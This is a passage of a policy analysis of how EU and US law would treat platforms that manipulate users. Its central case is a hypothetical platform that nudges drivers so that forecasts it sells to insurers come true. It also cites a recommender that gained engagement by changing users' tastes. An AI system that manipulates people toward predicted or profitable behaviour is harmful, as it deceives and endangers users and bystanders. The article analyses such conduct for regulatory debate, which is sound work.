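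The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban excludes practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices and data protection. The Act also might not apply to a ride-sharing company that sold driver scores, even if it applied to a social network that did the same, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that Uber's service was mainly transport.

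The European Commission has used the Act's rules on systemic risks against addictive design. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme from the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding. That year the Commission also opened proceedings against Meta over possible addictive effects on children. In its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, it suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective screen breaks and changing the recommender. It fined X in 2025, partly for deceptive design, because X sold a blue tick that people could mistake for proof of identity.

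If a large social network made drivers more dangerous to make its forecasts come true, the Commission could treat this as a failure to reduce a systemic risk, but only if it discovered what the network was doing.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

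In the insurer example, harm would be the easiest part to prove. A crash is significant harm, and the Act also counts harm to other people, such as a pedestrian. A regulator wouldn't have to show that the platform intended the harm. The technique would be harder to classify, because drivers can see a notification but don't know that the platform timed it to make a forecast come true. A regulator might consider this deceptive or just ordinary marketing. The ban would not cover a platform that nudged shoppers toward a bread forecast, because nobody would suffer significant harm.

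The proposed Digital Fairness Act would fill some of these gaps. Its ban on deceptive and manipulative design would apply to every business that deals with consumers through an online interface, even without significant harm. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the Act treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A notification that draws a driver back into an app could therefore count as influencing an economic decision, even if the driver buys nothing. But the Act would protect consumers, so it might not cover ride-sharing drivers, who use the app for work.

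The European Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission has also proposed an off switch for addictive features. The proposal leaves out a general ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, although the Commission's impact assessment had favoured one. The proposed Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which means December 2027 at the earliest.

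### What US law covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In the insurer example, the injury would be serious and drivers would get almost no benefit. The platform would probably argue that drivers could avoid the harm by silencing their phones. The FTC could reply that drivers had no reason to suspect the platform was steering them toward the behaviour it had predicted. The Amazon Prime case shows that the FTC can win large sums over interface design, but that case also relied on a specific law about online subscriptions.

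In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require a parent's consent before a platform shows someone under 18 an "addictive feed", roughly one that selects posts using data about the user. Both laws also restrict notifications at night. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while a challenge continued. These laws reduce a platform's influence without requiring proof that it manipulated a user. They would do little in the insurer example, because most drivers are adults.

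### Is the insurer a victim or an accomplice?

If the platform hides that it pushes users toward predicted behaviour, the insurer is a victim and could sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract. It might recover what it paid for the scores and what it lost by setting the wrong premiums. It would still have to prove that the platform pushed users, and audit rights would help it do so.

Injured drivers and pedestrians would have a stronger claim against the platform than against the insurer. In 2021 a US appeals court let the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The court ruled that the law shielding platforms from liability for users' posts did not apply, because the claim was about Snap's own design. New EU rules for products sold after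 9 December 2026 treat software as a product and don't require an injured person to prove negligence.

The insurer becomes complicit if it learns about the push and keeps buying, which it might do because, as the 1,000-driver example showed, an insurer can profit while the push lasts. Its legal position would depend on its role. The AI Act's ban covers companies that supply or use a manipulative system, and an insurer that only buys scores doesn't use the notification software. If it asked the platform to keep the forecasts accurate by influencing drivers, a court would have more reason to hold it responsible too.

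The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require brands that pay influencers to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers follow the rules. Legislators could place a similar duty on businesses that buy predictions about people, to deal with those that avoid asking questions.

Drivers may also have rights over the scores themselves. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit-scoring company makes an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on its score. If the same reasoning applies to driver scores, drivers could challenge a score with the platform as well as the insurer.

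### The case against broad rules

Strict limits on influence could remove features that people like. Personalised recommendations help listeners find podcasts, and an app that helps people quit smoking has to change their behaviour. Carroll and colleagues' penalty reduced the recommender's engagement by 30%. But users lost less than that, because the recommender without a penalty got its higher engagement partly by changing their tastes. A rule can also allow influence that people have asked for, as they do when they install an app to quit smoking.

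Vague definitions are a more serious problem. Every advertisement tries to influence people, and a company can't easily tell in advance when a regulator will call this manipulation. Sibony and colleagues welcome much of the Digital Fairness Act but have questions about its scope and coherence. The proposal's blacklist of designs that would always be illegal would give companies more certainty. The Commission could extend the list without new legislation, though the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over how much of the law the Commission may write by itself. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations and so could be expected to support the proposal, argues in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) that it would provide clearer guardrails.

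Rules also cost money, especially for small companies that have to redesign their websites. The Commission estimates that its proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per EU resident (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The estimate includes the value of lost time, which is hard to measure.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal still leaves too much to users. The experiment on X supports this concern, because turning off the algorithmic feed did little to undo its influence on political views.

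In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech is also an obstacle to broad rules. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression. But it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which would include many of the feeds critics call addictive.

A narrower rule would avoid many of these objections by barring a company that sells a forecast about people from using that forecast as a target when influencing them. Regulators wouldn't have to define manipulation, and users would lose little, since they rarely benefit from being moved toward a forecast that someone else has bought. The rule would be hard to enforce without inspecting the platform's software and records, and it would need an exception for cases where people want the forecast to come true, as when a delivery company pays its couriers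 to arrive at the predicted time.
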